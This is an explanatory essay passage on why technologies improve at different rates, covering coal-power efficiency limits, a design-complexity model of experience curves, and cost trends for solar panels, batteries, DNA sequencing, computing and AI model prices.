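Coal-fired electricity is an example of a product with a part that can't keep improving. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) separated its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006 into fuel, construction and other components. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Efficiency rose more than tenfold over 80 years, then stayed at 32% to 34% for five decades. Current designs have a theoretical limit of about 46%, and getting closer to it would require more expensive plants.

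The cost of building coal power plants fell until 1970, then rose for two decades, partly because of pollution controls. The price of coal fluctuated without a long-term trend. Fuel limits how much better construction can reduce the cost of electricity. If fuel makes up half the cost, even free power plants would at most halve the price. Chips don't have a comparable limit, because the raw silicon in them costs very little.

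In 2011 McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, with the physicist Sidney Redner, proposed a more general reason why some technologies improve slowly. They modelled a technology as a set of parts, in which changing one part forces changes in others. Inventors try new designs at random and keep the ones that cost less. In the simplest version:

1. Each part's cost is a random number between 0 and 1, and inventors must replace d connected parts together.
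2. Once the parts' total cost, c, is low, the chance that a random new set beats it is proportional to c^d.
3. The number of attempts needed to reach a cost of c therefore grows as c^(−d).
4. After N attempts, the cost is roughly proportional to N^(−1/d).

If the number of attempts rises in proportion to cumulative production, cost follows an experience curve with w = 1/d. Halving the cost takes twice as many attempts when inventors can change one part at a time (d = 1), but eight times as many when they must change three together (d = 3). For w to match Lafond and colleagues' estimates, d would have to be about 1.2 for transistors, 2.6 for solar panels and 14 for wind turbines.

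These values of d are only the improvement rates in another form. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure complexity from the designs and check whether it predicts how fast each technology improves. Chips might not come out as simple, because everything that goes into a new node must work together, which seems to suggest a large d. The theory could still be right if engineers can divide that work into parts with few effects on each other.

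*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, by Magee's group, attributes different improvement rates partly to interactions between parts and partly to how performance changes with a product's size. Size distinguishes chips from solar panels better than complexity does, because transistors improve as they shrink, whereas shrinking a panel doesn't increase its output. Both factors could also help explain why Bloom and colleagues found that research difficulty rose much more slowly for chips than for most other technologies.

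### Solar panels, batteries and DNA sequencing

The price of solar panels has fallen by about 75% a decade, or by half every five years. Silicon cells fell from $76.67 per watt in 1977 to $0.36 in 2014, a roughly 200-fold improvement. Over the same 37 years, computing price-performance that doubled every 2.5 years would have improved about 28,500-fold.

For other technologies, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, provide a recent comparison. They estimated the cost for an AI model to reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell 13-fold a year, which they put at four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. These multiples make sense only for logarithmic rates. Dividing 13 by 18 gives less than one, which would mean that batteries had become more expensive. Read as logarithmic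 rates, they imply the following:

| Technology | How many times faster AI prices fell | Years for price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed level of performance | – | 0.27 |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 1.1 |
| Computing | 6 | 1.6 |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 4.9 |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | 15 |

The computing figure is close to Epoch AI's 1.7 years for AI chips. Cheaper chips therefore explain only about a sixth of the fall in AI prices on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest must come from better models and software, or from lower profits.

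DNA sequencing improved faster than computing, although its main task is chemical. The biggest gains came after 2007, when laboratories adopted machines that read millions of tiny DNA fragments at once. Engineers improve these machines the way they improve chips, by fitting more small, similar operations into the same space. Sequencing also partly depends on computing, since the machines use electronic sensors and need computers to assemble the results. Its pace hasn't been steady. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends in high technology as a series of S-curves, each from a different innovation.

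Silicon alone does not explain the trend. Solar panels use silicon but improved slowly, while hard disks and DNA sequencing improved quickly by other means. Silicon mattered to computing because engineers could make very small switches from it.

Competition alone can't explain the difference either. Solar manufacturers compete fiercely, often on little more than price, and battery makers also face strong rivals, but both technologies have improved about a third as fast as computing. Competition may still affect how quickly buyers receive an improvement, even where the technology determines how large it can be. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of AI performance falls by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until rivals catch up.

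The comparison also depends on what counts as output. Operations per dollar measures what shrinking transistors improves most, while a watt of solar power is as useful today as it was in 1977. The price of whole computers has fallen much more slowly than the price of computation. Computing would still improve faster than solar panels on most measures, but by less than operations per dollar suggests.
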